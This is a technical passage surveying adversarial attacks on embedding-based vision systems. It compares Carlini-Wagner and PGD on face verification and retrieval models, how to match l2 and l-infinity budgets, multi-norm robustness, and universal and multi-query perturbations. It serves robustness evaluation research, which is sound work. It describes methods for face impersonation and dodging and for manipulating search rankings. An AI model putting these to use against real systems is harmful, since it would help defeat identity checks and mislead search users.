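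This equality holds only at the start. Once the query moves away from the positive, the positive's hinge has zero gradient, and the attack only pulls the query towards the negative until the negative is inside the old threshold. In the two-input example, that threshold is 1.41, while at the true boundary both items are 1.68 away. Driving the penalty to zero would take a change of 0.293 instead of 0.164. A fine enough search over $c$ would stop earlier, at about 0.167, but the guides would still be out of date in a crowded gallery. The 2020 attack therefore recomputes the threshold and the guides every few steps (every 20 in the comparison below).

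The starting point also matters. After a first run from the clean image, the attack restarts from each of the nearest wrong-class images, which the model already misclassifies, and shrinks the change from there. Success is then almost guaranteed, and the attack only has to make the change small. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea against face systems that return only a yes or a no. To impersonate someone, the attack starts from that person's photograph and moves towards the attacker's own, accepting only steps that keep the match. Its objective is in effect the Carlini-Wagner one with an infinite $c$.

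Sitawarin and Wagner tested the attacks on a raw-pixel classifier that separates handwritten threes from fives, with 1,000 training images of each. They compared the attacks with a quadratic-programming attack, which is exact for $k = 1$ but has to skip most of the possible neighbour sets for larger $k$. The table gives the mean l2 size of the changes.

| Neighbours that vote | Quadratic programming | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
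|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.475 (exact) | 3.434 | 2.748 |
| 3 | 2.986 | 3.913 | 2.967 |
| 5 | 3.247 | 3.976 | 3.091 |

With one neighbour, the 2019 attack overestimates the minimum change by 39% and the 2020 attack by 11%. The 11% error is a warning, because it arises on a problem with no neural network. For 100 images, the exact method took 30 hours and the 2020 attack took five minutes. With three or five neighbours, the 2020 attack finds smaller changes than the approximate quadratic program, but nobody knows how far either is from the true minimum.

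Which of the two attacks is used can reverse the conclusion about a defence. On MNIST, the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean change of 2.83 to fool an adversarially trained network. Sitawarin and Wagner then replaced the network's decision with a vote among five nearest neighbours, using the last convolutional layer as the embedding. The 2019 attack needed a mean change of 2.93 and failed on a few images, so the vote seemed to add robustness. The 2020 attack needed only 2.30 and succeeded on every image. For another scheme, which votes among 50 neighbours in a 64-number embedding, the mean change fell from 2.01 with the 2019 attack to 1.26 with the 2020 attack, below the 1.40 of the undefended network. They tested each model on the first 100 images it classified correctly, so the samples differ slightly, but not by enough to explain these gaps.

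In a nearest-neighbour vote, the number of wrong neighbours plays the role of $\kappa$. Deep kNN, a defence that counts neighbours at several layers of a network, assigns low credibility to an input when its neighbours disagree. The unmodified attack fooled the normally trained version with a mean change of 1.75. Requiring every neighbour to come from the wrong class raised the mean change to 4.03, which is clearly visible on a digit. An attacker who wants a whole page of wrong results should expect a similar increase in the change needed, compared with one who only wants a wrong first result.

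In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) build the missing class scores by approximating the output of the neighbour vote with a differentiable block, which they then attack. They report higher success rates and smaller changes to the input than earlier attacks. The approach depends on how closely the block imitates the vote. An attacker who adds a trained layer on top of an embedding faces the same difficulty.

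### One reference face and a threshold

Face verification needs neither a gallery nor a negative. In RobFR, Yang and colleagues attack a pair of photographs of the same person by altering one photograph, $x$, and leaving the reference $x^r$ alone:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(\tau - \|f(x')-f(x^r)\|_2^2,\; 0\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the model's verification threshold, which is 1.159 for FaceNet. A pair at squared distance 0.6 therefore has a penalty of 0.559, which reaches zero exactly when the system stops accepting the pair. This is called a dodging attack. An impersonation attack starts with two different people and reverses the sign inside the hinge, so the penalty falls as the altered face approaches the reference. This penalty has no $\kappa$, and since the system accepts only distances strictly below $\tau$, a small margin like $\Delta$ is sensible for impersonation.

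Pushing an embedding away from a single reference is a crude objective for retrieval, but it exactly matches the criterion for success in verification, where the system checks only the distance to the reference.

Yang and colleagues compared this attack with an iterated fixed-budget attack, essentially PGD without the random start, on pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The table gives the median size of the changes for some of their models, using the smallest successful budget for the iterated attack. Size is the root-mean-square change per input value (the l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values) on the 0-to-255 scale, so 0.54 is about half a level.

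| Model | Dodging, iterated | Dodging, Carlini-Wagner | Impersonation, iterated | Impersonation, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| ArcFace | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Adversarially trained with PGD | 2.37 | 2.06 | 2.37 | 2.14 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 1.36 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.67 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack found the smallest median change on all 15 undefended models, for both dodging and impersonation. Its advantage over the iterated attack was between 2% and 9%, rising to 13% for dodging on the adversarially trained model. Compressing the input seems almost twice as effective against the iterated attack as against Carlini-Wagner.

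The comparison slightly favours Carlini-Wagner, which had 100 steps per run while the iterated attack had 20. Some of the 2% to 9% gap may come from the extra steps. On classifiers, Cinà and colleagues found that a self-tuning PGD with a search over budgets matched the best minimum-perturbation attack, so we would expect about this small a gap.

These changes are also small enough for rounding to matter. Image files store pixel values as whole levels, so if the root-mean-square change is half a level, rounding probably erases many of the individual changes. Carlini and Wagner had this problem with their own attacks, so they round the finished image and, if the attack no longer works, adjust one pixel value at a time until it does. The RobFR figures are sound for ranking attacks, but the smallest change that survives in a saved photograph may be somewhat larger.

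Later work reuses the same components. *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity* (2026) describes an attack that alters the face region of a watermarked photograph until its cosine similarity to the enrolled image falls below the threshold, while limiting the distortion and keeping the hidden message readable. The altered photograph passes a check of its origin but fails face verification. But PGD is still the more common choice in this field. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) lists the fast gradient sign method, PGD and AdvFaces as the three popular attacks for hiding an identity.

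### Forcing the attack into a fixed budget

To compare Carlini-Wagner with PGD on retrieval models at the same l2 budget of 4, Panum and colleagues projected the change back into the budget after every step. They also disabled early stopping, because checking whether an attack has succeeded requires a search through the gallery. The table gives R@1 in percent for models they had trained with the contrastive loss to resist l2 attacks.

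| Data set | Clean | PGD, five steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 55.6 | 26.4 | 40.6 |
| CARS196 | 71.6 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| SOP | 66.3 | 51.6 | 63.2 |
| VisualPhish | 76.0 | 56.6 | 67.8 |

PGD is the stronger attack here, the opposite of the order in RobFR. On the product photographs, five steps of PGD lowered R@1 by 15 points, while Carlini-Wagner lowered it by only 3. Models trained with the triplet loss show the same pattern, with R@1 on CUB200 at 27.2% under PGD and 42.0% under Carlini-Wagner.

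Much of the reversal comes from how each experiment scores attacks. RobFR scores an attack by the size of its change, which is the quantity that Carlini-Wagner minimises. Panum and colleagues score it by R@1 at a fixed budget, where a change of size 3.9 counts the same as one of size 1, so the size term only weakens the attack. In the two-input example with a budget of 0.2, Carlini-Wagner with $c = 0.03$ stops at a change of 0.053, about a quarter of the budget, and leaves the ranking intact. Projection can't help, because it only shortens a change. An l2 PGD step of 0.2 uses the whole budget and puts the negative 0.13 closer than the positive.

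A larger $c$ makes the attack succeed at some point during optimisation, but the final image may still fail if nobody checks the intermediate ones. With $\kappa = 0$, the optimiser goes back to shrinking the change as soon as the attack succeeds, so the image hovers around the boundary and may end on either side. Carlini-Wagner normally avoids this by saving the smallest successful change found so far. The binary search also uses these checks to determine whether to raise or lower $c$, so an attack without them probably has to use the same $c$ for every image.

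The projection may also weaken the attack, because it can disturb an optimiser with momentum just as clipping pixel values does. Panum and colleagues acknowledge that their modifications and settings may have made the attack weaker. They don't report the penalty, the value of $c$ or the number of steps, so we can't tell which fault mattered most.

Carlini-Wagner doesn't have to fall so far behind PGD under a fixed budget. Panum and colleagues took the idea of clipping from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), but that paper describes a different procedure. Tramèr and Boneh run the attack without a budget, then discard any change that is too large. They compared it with a much stronger PGD, with 100 steps and 40 restarts, on six MNIST classifiers at an l2 budget of 2. The accuracies after the two attacks were within one point of each other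 on four classifiers, and Carlini-Wagner was 4 to 5 points stronger on the other two. This suggests that the 14-point deficit on CUB200 comes mostly from how Panum and colleagues ran the attack. Tramèr and Boneh's procedure would also work for retrieval, but it would need more gallery searches. An attacker who can't run that many can drop the size term and run PGD on the distance gap.

Panum and colleagues describe their Carlini-Wagner results as a lower bound on robustness because the attack may not be optimal. But the accuracy left after an attack is an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it further. Both their PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks look for changes of l2 size at most 4, and PGD had already cut the CUB200 model's R@1 to 26.4%. The model's robustness within that limit therefore can't be higher than 26.4%, whatever Carlini-Wagner finds.

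## How can l2 and l-infinity attacks be compared?

Panum and colleagues use both an l2 budget of 4, which limits the overall size of the change to an image, and an l-infinity budget of 0.01, which limits the change to each input value. The l2 budget allows every change that the l-infinity budget allows, so the two sets of results can be checked against each other.

### One ball inside the other

For any change $\delta$ to an image with $d$ input values,

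$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The right-hand inequality holds because if no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the squared changes add up to at most $d\varepsilon^2$. The l-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which is the set of all changes with l-infinity norm at most $\varepsilon$, therefore lies inside the l2 ball of radius $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Their boundaries meet only at the corners of the l-infinity ball, where every value changes by exactly $\varepsilon$.

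The left-hand inequality puts the l2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ inside the l-infinity ball of the same radius, but this is nearly useless for images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an l2 budget of 4 can change 16 values from 0 to 1, so only an l-infinity budget of at least 1, which allows any change, would contain it. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the inequalities to extend proofs about l2 attacks to l-infinity attacks with a different radius. That works for a proof, but the radius can be off by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$, which is 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

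Panum and colleagues use images of this size, with $d = 150{,}528$. Their l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 fits inside an l2 ball of radius 3.88, which is within their l2 budget of 4. The l2 attacker may use every image available to the l-infinity attacker, plus many others, so the best l2 attack must do at least as much damage. The table gives the R@1, in percent, of their normally trained models under five-step PGD.

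| Data set | Training loss | l2, budget 4 | l-infinity, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | contrastive | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| CUB200 | triplet | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| CARS196 | contrastive | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| CARS196 | triplet | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| SOP | contrastive | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| SOP | triplet | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| VisualPhish | contrastive | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| VisualPhish | triplet | 34.6 | 20.8 |

The models kept more accuracy under the l2 attack in all eight rows, even though that attack allowed a larger set of changes. It must therefore have missed perturbations that would have lowered accuracy further, so the l-infinity column is a better estimate of l2 robustness than the l2 column. On CUB200, for example, the contrastive model's R@1 within an l2 budget of 4 is at most 3.9%, but the l2 attack only reduced it to 8.6%.

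This argument assumes that both budgets are on the same pixel scale. Panum and colleagues give a pixel range of 0 to 1 only for a synthetic data set, and they rescale the pixels of their photographs with a mean and standard deviation before training. If both budgets apply to the rescaled values, the argument still holds, because the inequality is true for any vector. It also holds if only the l-infinity budget applies to them, because 0.01 is then a smaller change to the original pixels. It fails if the l-infinity budget applies to original pixels and the l2 budget to rescaled ones. With the usual standard deviations, an l2 ball would then need a radius of about 17 to contain the l-infinity ball, far above 4. This mixture is unlikely, because Panum and colleagues use one notation for both budgets and one attack algorithm.

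The l2 results may be weak because the attack maximises the distance from a single positive rather than the chance of a wrong first result. Five steps may also be too few for the l2 attack to follow the network's curvature. Whatever the cause, the evaluator can correct the l2 robustness figure with little extra computation by also testing the l-infinity images as l2 attacks and counting a query as robust only if it survives both. Starting the l2 attack from the l-infinity result also makes sense.

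Weak l2 attacks are also a problem for classifiers. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack, the standard test, with their own attack ensembles on 13 classifiers not used to build them. On average, their ensembles lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack at its usual l2 budgets, but by 0.2 points less under l-infinity. One ImageNet classifier had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack's l2 attack and 15.5% under theirs. They suggest that l-infinity attacks are close to their limit because researchers have worked on them the most. Comparing norms can therefore make models look more robust to l2 changes than they are.

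### What a locally linear model predicts

We know from the inclusion which budget is larger, but not by how much the damage should differ. We can estimate this difference with a linear approximation. Let $h$ be an attack objective that is negative while the attack fails and reaches zero when it succeeds, such as the distance to the nearest positive minus the distance to the nearest negative. Suppose $h$ has to rise by $b$, and near the image it changes by $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is its gradient.

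Within an l2 budget $\varepsilon$, the largest possible rise is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, from a change along the gradient. Within an l-infinity budget it is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where the l1 norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the attacker gets it from a sign step of size $\varepsilon$, like the one in PGD. The smallest successful changes are therefore

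$$\varepsilon_2 = \frac{b}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \varepsilon_\infty = \frac{b}{\|g\|_1}.$$

To put the two on one scale, divide the l2 size by $\sqrt{d}$. This gives the normalised l2 norm, the root-mean-square size that RobFR reports. The unknown $b$ then cancels:

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon_2/\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon_\infty} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is 1 if all the entries of the gradient have the same size and $1/\sqrt{d}$ if only one is nonzero. For entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution, it is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. It can't exceed 1 for any model, linear or not, because a successful l-infinity change of size $\varepsilon$ has a root-mean-square size of at most $\varepsilon$.

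In the two-input example used for PGD, the smallest change that reverses the order has size $1/\sqrt{37} \approx 0.164$ in l2 and $1/7 \approx 0.143$ in l-infinity. The l2 size is larger, but dividing it by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.116, which is 0.81 times the l-infinity size. This ratio exactly matches the formula's value, $(6+1)/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{37}) \approx 0.81$, because the boundary $6x_1 + x_2 = -1$ is a straight line.

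Yang and colleagues measured the minimum l2 and l-infinity perturbations for face verification models, using the same iterated attack in both norms. The table gives their medians for dodging attacks on the 0-to-255 scale, and the ratios are calculated from those medians.

| Model | Normalised l2 | l-infinity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| SphereFace | 0.58 | 1.06 | 0.55 |
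| ArcFace | 0.83 | 1.53 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| Trained with PGD, l-infinity budget 8 | 2.37 | 10.34 | 0.23 |
| Trained with TRADES, l-infinity budget 8 | 2.70 | 10.59 | 0.25 |

(TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that weighs clean accuracy against stability.) The ratio lies between 0.50 and 0.55 for all 15 undefended models, even though they range from about 1 million to 44 million parameters and use different training losses. It lies between 0.17 and 0.25 for the six adversarially trained models.

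A ratio below 0.80 suggests that the gradient is concentrated on part of the image. If a share $s$ of the input values had Gaussian gradients and the rest had none, the ratio would be $0.80\sqrt{s}$, so a ratio of 0.50 corresponds to about 40% of the values and a ratio of 0.23 to about 8%. Concentration is plausible for faces, because the areas around the eyes and nose matter most for recognition. An l2 attacker can exploit it by using most of the budget where the gradient is large, whereas an l-infinity attacker can't change the important pixels any more than the others.

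l-infinity training may increase the concentration. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for small budgets, training on attacked images amounts to adding a penalty on the gradient's dual norm, which is the l1 norm for l-infinity attacks and the l2 norm for l2 attacks. An l1 penalty tends to produce vectors with many entries near zero, and a gradient of that kind gives a low $\rho$. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 8, which is not obviously small, so this is a likely explanation rather than a proof.

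The ratios have other possible causes. They are ratios of medians, and the median image in one norm may not be the median image in the other. They also depend on which attacks are used. Replacing the iterated l2 attack on FaceNet with Carlini-Wagner lowers the l2 median to 0.54 and the ratio to 0.46. If the l-infinity attack overshoots the true minimum by more than the l2 attack does, the ratio falls even though the gradient is no more concentrated.

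Two budgets can be compared by their budget ratio, which is the l2 budget divided by the product of $\sqrt{d}$ and the l-infinity budget. In a linear model, the l2 attack is stronger if this ratio exceeds $\rho$, and the l-infinity attack is stronger if it is below $\rho$. The ratio for Panum and colleagues is $4/3.88$, or 1.03. Their l2 attack should have raised the objective 1.3 times as far as their l-infinity attack if $\rho$ is 0.80, and about twice as far if $\rho$ is 0.50.

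The random start doesn't explain the shortfall, at least while the network is roughly linear. If an l2 attack starts on the surface of the ball at a right angle to the gradient, five steps of size 1.6 still bring the change along the gradient to 3.79 out of a possible 4. Curvature and the mismatch between the objective and R@1 are therefore more likely causes.

### Matching budgets by formula

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* recommends setting $\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, because the l_p norm of a change grows like $d^{1/p}$ when each pixel changes by a fixed amount. For l2, this is the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, with a budget ratio of 1. This rule has the advantage that results don't depend on image size. Doubling a photograph's width and height by repeating its pixels doubles the l2 norm of any change but leaves the normalised l2 norm and the l-infinity norm the same. Yang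 and colleagues adopted the normalised norm because their face models take inputs of different sizes.

The $\sqrt{d}$ rule is biased, however, because at a budget ratio of 1 the l2 ball contains the whole l-infinity ball, so every model must be at least as vulnerable in l2. Yang and colleagues conclude that l-infinity training gives less robustness against l2 attacks than against l-infinity attacks. The raw medians of 2.37 for l2 and 10.34 for l-infinity can't support this by themselves, since the l2 median would be smaller for any model. The improvement over undefended models is better evidence. The PGD-trained model's l2 median is 2.6 times that of the most robust undefended model, and its l-infinity median is 5.8 times as large. Compared with FaceNet, the factors are 4.0 and 8.8. The protection therefore carries over only partly to l2.

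Another rule chooses radii that give the two balls the same volume. *Some Constructions of Private, Efficient, and Optimal $K$-Norm and Elliptic Gaussian Noise* (2023) lists the volumes: $(2\varepsilon)^d$ for the l-infinity ball, and $(\sqrt{\pi}\,r)^d / \Gamma(1+d/2)$ for the l2 ball, where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. Setting them equal gives

$$r = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\Gamma\!\left(1+\tfrac{d}{2}\right)^{1/d} \approx 0.484\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d} \quad \text{for large } d.$$

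This rule matches an l-infinity budget of 0.01 to an l2 budget of 1.88 on images with 150,528 values. Neither ball contains the other, so this rule avoids the bias of the $\sqrt{d}$ rule.

But the volume of a ball has little to do with how much damage an attack can do within it. On images this large, a 1% increase in the radius multiplies the volume by about $10^{650}$, while it raises the objective of a linear model by 1%. The balls also hardly overlap. A circle and a square of equal area share 91% of their area, but *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the shared fraction falls to zero as $d$ grows. A random point in the l-infinity ball has a root-mean-square change of $0.577\varepsilon$, but the l2 ball of equal volume allows only $0.484\varepsilon$. A random point in the l2 ball exceeds the l-infinity limit at about 4% of its values.

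The paper infers that a defence with full protection in one norm may offer none in the other. This is true of guarantees, but attackers don't choose random points. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) checked where adversarial images lie. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the l2 adversarial images lay inside the l-infinity ball. The opposite happened for l1 and l-infinity. Most of the l1 ball's volume lies inside the l-infinity ball, but none of the l1 adversarial images did. In both comparisons, the overlap in volume poorly predicted whether attacks in one norm are also attacks in the other.

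### Matching budgets by trained models

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measure the strength of a budget by the accuracy of the best defence against it. For an attack $A$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, they train several models against $A$ with different training budgets and record the highest accuracy that any of them keeps at $\varepsilon$, which they call the adversarial training accuracy, $\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$. By this measure, two budgets in different norms are equally strong if their ATA values are equal.

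They also use ATA to score a new model $M$ over six budgets for each attack:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

A UAR of 80 means that the model reaches 80% of the accuracy of models trained specifically against that attack. The budgets they consider range from the largest one that adversarial training can almost completely withstand to one that brings the trained model's accuracy below 25% or confuses people. They double the budget repeatedly between these limits and pick the six values whose ATAs best match those of the l-infinity attack.

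The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR, l-infinity | UAR, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| l-infinity, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 |
| l-infinity, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 |
| l-infinity, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 |
| l2, budget 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 |
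| l2, budget 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 |

Training against larger l2 budgets improved the score in both norms, but l-infinity training beyond a budget of about 4 reduced the l2 score. Some of this asymmetry arises because of how the l2 and l-infinity balls fit inside each other. An l2 ball of radius 4,800 contains the l-infinity ball of radius 12.4, so a model that withstands all attacks within the first also withstands all attacks within the second. The largest l2 ball inside an l-infinity ball of radius 32 has a radius of 32, less than 1% of 4,800.

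Unlike any formula, ATA compares budgets by how hard they are to defend against. It takes a lot of compute (Kang and colleagues trained 48 models), and its values depend on the data set, the network, the training methods available at the time and the quality of the attacks. If the l2 attack is poor, the trained models' accuracy comes out too high, and the l2 budget looks weaker than it is.

Panum and colleagues also trained retrieval models against each of their two attacks, and the results show how this can go wrong. With the contrastive loss, the l2-trained and l-infinity-trained models differed by at most 2 points in R@1 under the attacks they were trained against on cars, products and screenshots, so the two budgets look about equally strong. On CUB200, however, the l2-trained model kept an R@1 of 26.4% under the l2 attack, while the l-infinity-trained model kept 20.3% under the l-infinity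 attack. If 26.4% were accurate, the l2-trained model would also keep at least 26.4% under l-infinity attacks, because the l2 ball contains the l-infinity ball, and so it would beat the model trained against them. That is possible, but a weak l2 attack would produce the same numbers. Panum and colleagues attacked each defended model only in the norm it was trained on. Running the l-infinity attack on the l2-trained model would help to tell the two explanations apart.

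### Medians and whole curves

Reporting the median minimum perturbation avoids choosing a budget, but the median still has the units of its norm, so comparing norms requires a conversion such as dividing by $\sqrt{d}$. The median also reduces the whole data set to one value. If half the pairs in a test set need a change of 0.5 and the other half a change of 5, the median gives almost no information about either group.

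A curve of attack success against budget gives more information than a result at one budget, and Yang and colleagues plot one for each model. Scionis and colleagues give the strongest evidence that results at a single budget mislead. They reran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the classifiers at each. Under l2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places as the budget varied, and under l-infinity on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. Some models that were more robust than another at the usual budget were less robust than it at larger budgets. The ranking of two retrieval models by R@1 could easily reverse in the same way when the budget changes.

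Curves in different norms still have different horizontal axes. Scionis and colleagues avoid converting between them by scoring each model against other models in the same norm. For each image, they find the smallest perturbation that fools each model in their pool, then take the largest of these. They use these largest values to build the curve of an ideal defence. A model's score is the area under its own curve as a percentage of the area under the ideal one. On CIFAR-10, the model that ranked first of 20 under l-infinity, with a score of 87.7, ranked 16th under l2, with 54.2. A model trained against l2 attacks ranked first under l2, with 82.0, and 12th under l-infinity, with 54.5.

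These scores show when a model specialises in one norm. They don't measure the relative strength of l2 and l-infinity attacks, because they depend on which models are in the pool. Adding a much better l2 defence would lower every other model's l2 score without changing the models themselves.

### Robustness to several norms at once

An attacker may use a norm that the defender didn't expect. Researchers who study multi-norm robustness therefore measure union accuracy, which *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines as the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every attack considered, usually l1, l2 and l-infinity. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy and is often lower. If 40 of 100 images survive the l2 attack and 40 survive the l-infinity attack, but only 30 survive both, the union accuracy is 30%.

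Union accuracy can be far lower than the usual l-infinity accuracy. Across ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that accuracy in the worst norm averaged 23.5 points below accuracy under l-infinity attack. l1 attacks, which favour large changes to a few pixels, consistently lowered accuracy the most in models trained against l-infinity attacks.

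The meaning of union accuracy depends on the budgets, and recent papers choose quite different combinations. The table converts each combination into a budget ratio, assuming ImageNet images are 224 by 224 pixels. A ratio above 1 means the l2 ball contains the l-infinity ball.

| Work | Data | l-infinity | l2 | Budget ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scionis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
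| Scionis and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 0.49 |
| Zhang and Wang | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Zhang and Wang | ImageNet-100 | 4/255 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Panum and colleagues | retrieval sets | 0.01 | 4 | 1.03 |

*S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on weight statistics to adversarial training, reports union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The first set includes an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 1.5 (a ratio of 0.86), and the second includes 2/255 and 0.5 (a ratio of 1.15). In the second set, the l-infinity ball lies entirely inside the l2 ball, so with a perfect l2 attack, only the l1 and l2 tests would affect union accuracy.

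The results of Scionis and colleagues fit the idea that the budget ratio decides which norm's attack lowers accuracy more. At a ratio of 0.49 on ImageNet, the l2 attack lowered accuracy more than the l-infinity attack on all ten l-infinity-trained models. One model kept 45.3% accuracy under l-infinity and 4.8% under l2. At a ratio of 0.29 on CIFAR-10, the l-infinity attack lowered accuracy more on ten of the twelve l-infinity-trained models. Whether a model is "more robust to l2 than to l-infinity" therefore often depends on the budgets as much as on the model.

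Training against several norms usually means attacking each image in every norm and learning from the strongest attack. Zhang and Wang argue that one set of weights then has to serve competing aims. They train one network against l1 attacks and another against l-infinity attacks, connect the two by a curve through the space of network weights, and train the curve so that networks along it resist l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. They then combine the most sensitive layers of several networks from the curve into one model. For each image, a small router picks which version of each of these layers to use. The method improved on the union accuracy of the best earlier defence they tested by a modest 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100, the earlier defences kept only about 18% accuracy under l-infinity attacks alone, so their union accuracy could be no higher than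 that.

None of this multi-norm work tests a ranking model. In the nearest equivalents, Yang and colleagues trained face models against l-infinity attacks and tested them against each norm separately, and Panum and colleagues trained each of their retrieval models against one norm. Neither paper reports how many pairs or queries survive both attacks. The measure would be easy to apply to retrieval, since a union R@1 would count the queries whose nearest neighbour keeps the right class under every attack.

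The budgets would need more thought, because with 4 for l2 and 0.01 for l-infinity, robustness to the union of the two attacks is the same as l2 robustness alone. The l-infinity attack then serves only as a check on the l2 attack. If retrieval models had a ratio of about 0.5, like Yang and colleagues' undefended face models, an l2 budget of about 1.9 would be as strong as an l-infinity budget of 0.01, and neither test would be redundant. For a model trained against l-infinity attacks, with a ratio nearer 0.23, the equally strong l2 budget would be about 0.9.

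## Can one perturbation work against many queries or many images?

A seller who alters a product photograph usually wants it to rank high in many searches. The candidate-attack loss allows for this, because it adds up its hinges over a set of queries $Q$. With one query, the other gallery items only determine when PGD stops. With several, they also affect the direction of each step, since the gradient is

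$$\nabla L_{\text{CA+}} = \sum_{q \in Q} n_q\, \nabla d(q,\tilde c),$$

where $n_q$ is the number of items still ahead of the candidate for query $q$. The queries for which the candidate ranks worst pull hardest, and pulls in opposite directions cancel out.

Even an unlimited perturbation budget can't bring a candidate close to two queries that are far apart. If $w$ queries are at right angles to one another, the best compromise on the unit sphere has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{w}$ with each of them, or 0.71 for two queries, 0.45 for five and 0.32 for ten.

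Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on undefended models. The table gives the candidate's mean rank percentile after the attack. Before the attack, it is about 50 for the raising attack and near 0 for the lowering attack, as in their single-query tests.

| Attack on one candidate | Budget | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise, Fashion-MNIST | 77/255 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 22.8 |
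| Raise, MNIST | 77/255 | 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Raise, CARS196 | 2/255 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 21.9 | 26.6 |
| Lower, Fashion-MNIST | 77/255 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Lower, CARS196 | 2/255 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.6 |

Adding a second query weakens the raising attack more than adding any later query. On Fashion-MNIST, this is probably because two random queries usually come from different classes. A candidate halfway between the two classes still ranks behind the 1,000 images of each query's own class. Those images are a tenth of the gallery, so the candidate's percentile is about 10 or worse for both queries.

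Adding queries hardly weakens the lowering attack, because its queries all come from the 1% of items closest to the candidate and so lie near one another. Moving the candidate away from one query also moves it away from the others. The spread of the queries matters more than their number.

### One perturbation for every image

An attacker can also share one perturbation among many images. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$, computed in advance, that the attacker adds to any query without further optimisation. Li and colleagues look for one that spoils a landmark search by minimising a triplet loss over a whole set of training images:

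$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_i \big[\alpha + d\big(f(x_i+\delta), f(x_j)\big) - d\big(f(x_i+\delta), f(x_k)\big)\big]_+ .$$

Here $x_k$ comes from the same cluster of embeddings as $x_i$, $x_j$ comes from the cluster farthest from it, and $\alpha$ is a margin. The loss falls as each altered image moves away from its neighbours and towards the distant cluster. Because all the images share $\delta$, a pixel change that lowers the loss for a photograph of a tower but raises it equally for one of a bridge has no net benefit, so the optimisation keeps only changes that work on most photographs.

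A second version of the loss targets the whole ranked list. It treats the reversed list as the ideal ranking and weights each pair of items by how much swapping them would change NDCG, a standard ranking score in which the top positions count most.

Once $\delta$ reaches its limit at most pixels, clipping undoes further updates, so Li and colleagues halve the perturbation whenever this happens and continue. Retrieval systems accept images of any size, and a perturbation tuned to one size does poorly at others, so they also resize the images at random during the optimisation. On one AlexNet model, the perturbation then cut retrieval scores by an average of 56.9%, compared with 16.9% when they optimised only at the size used to train the network.

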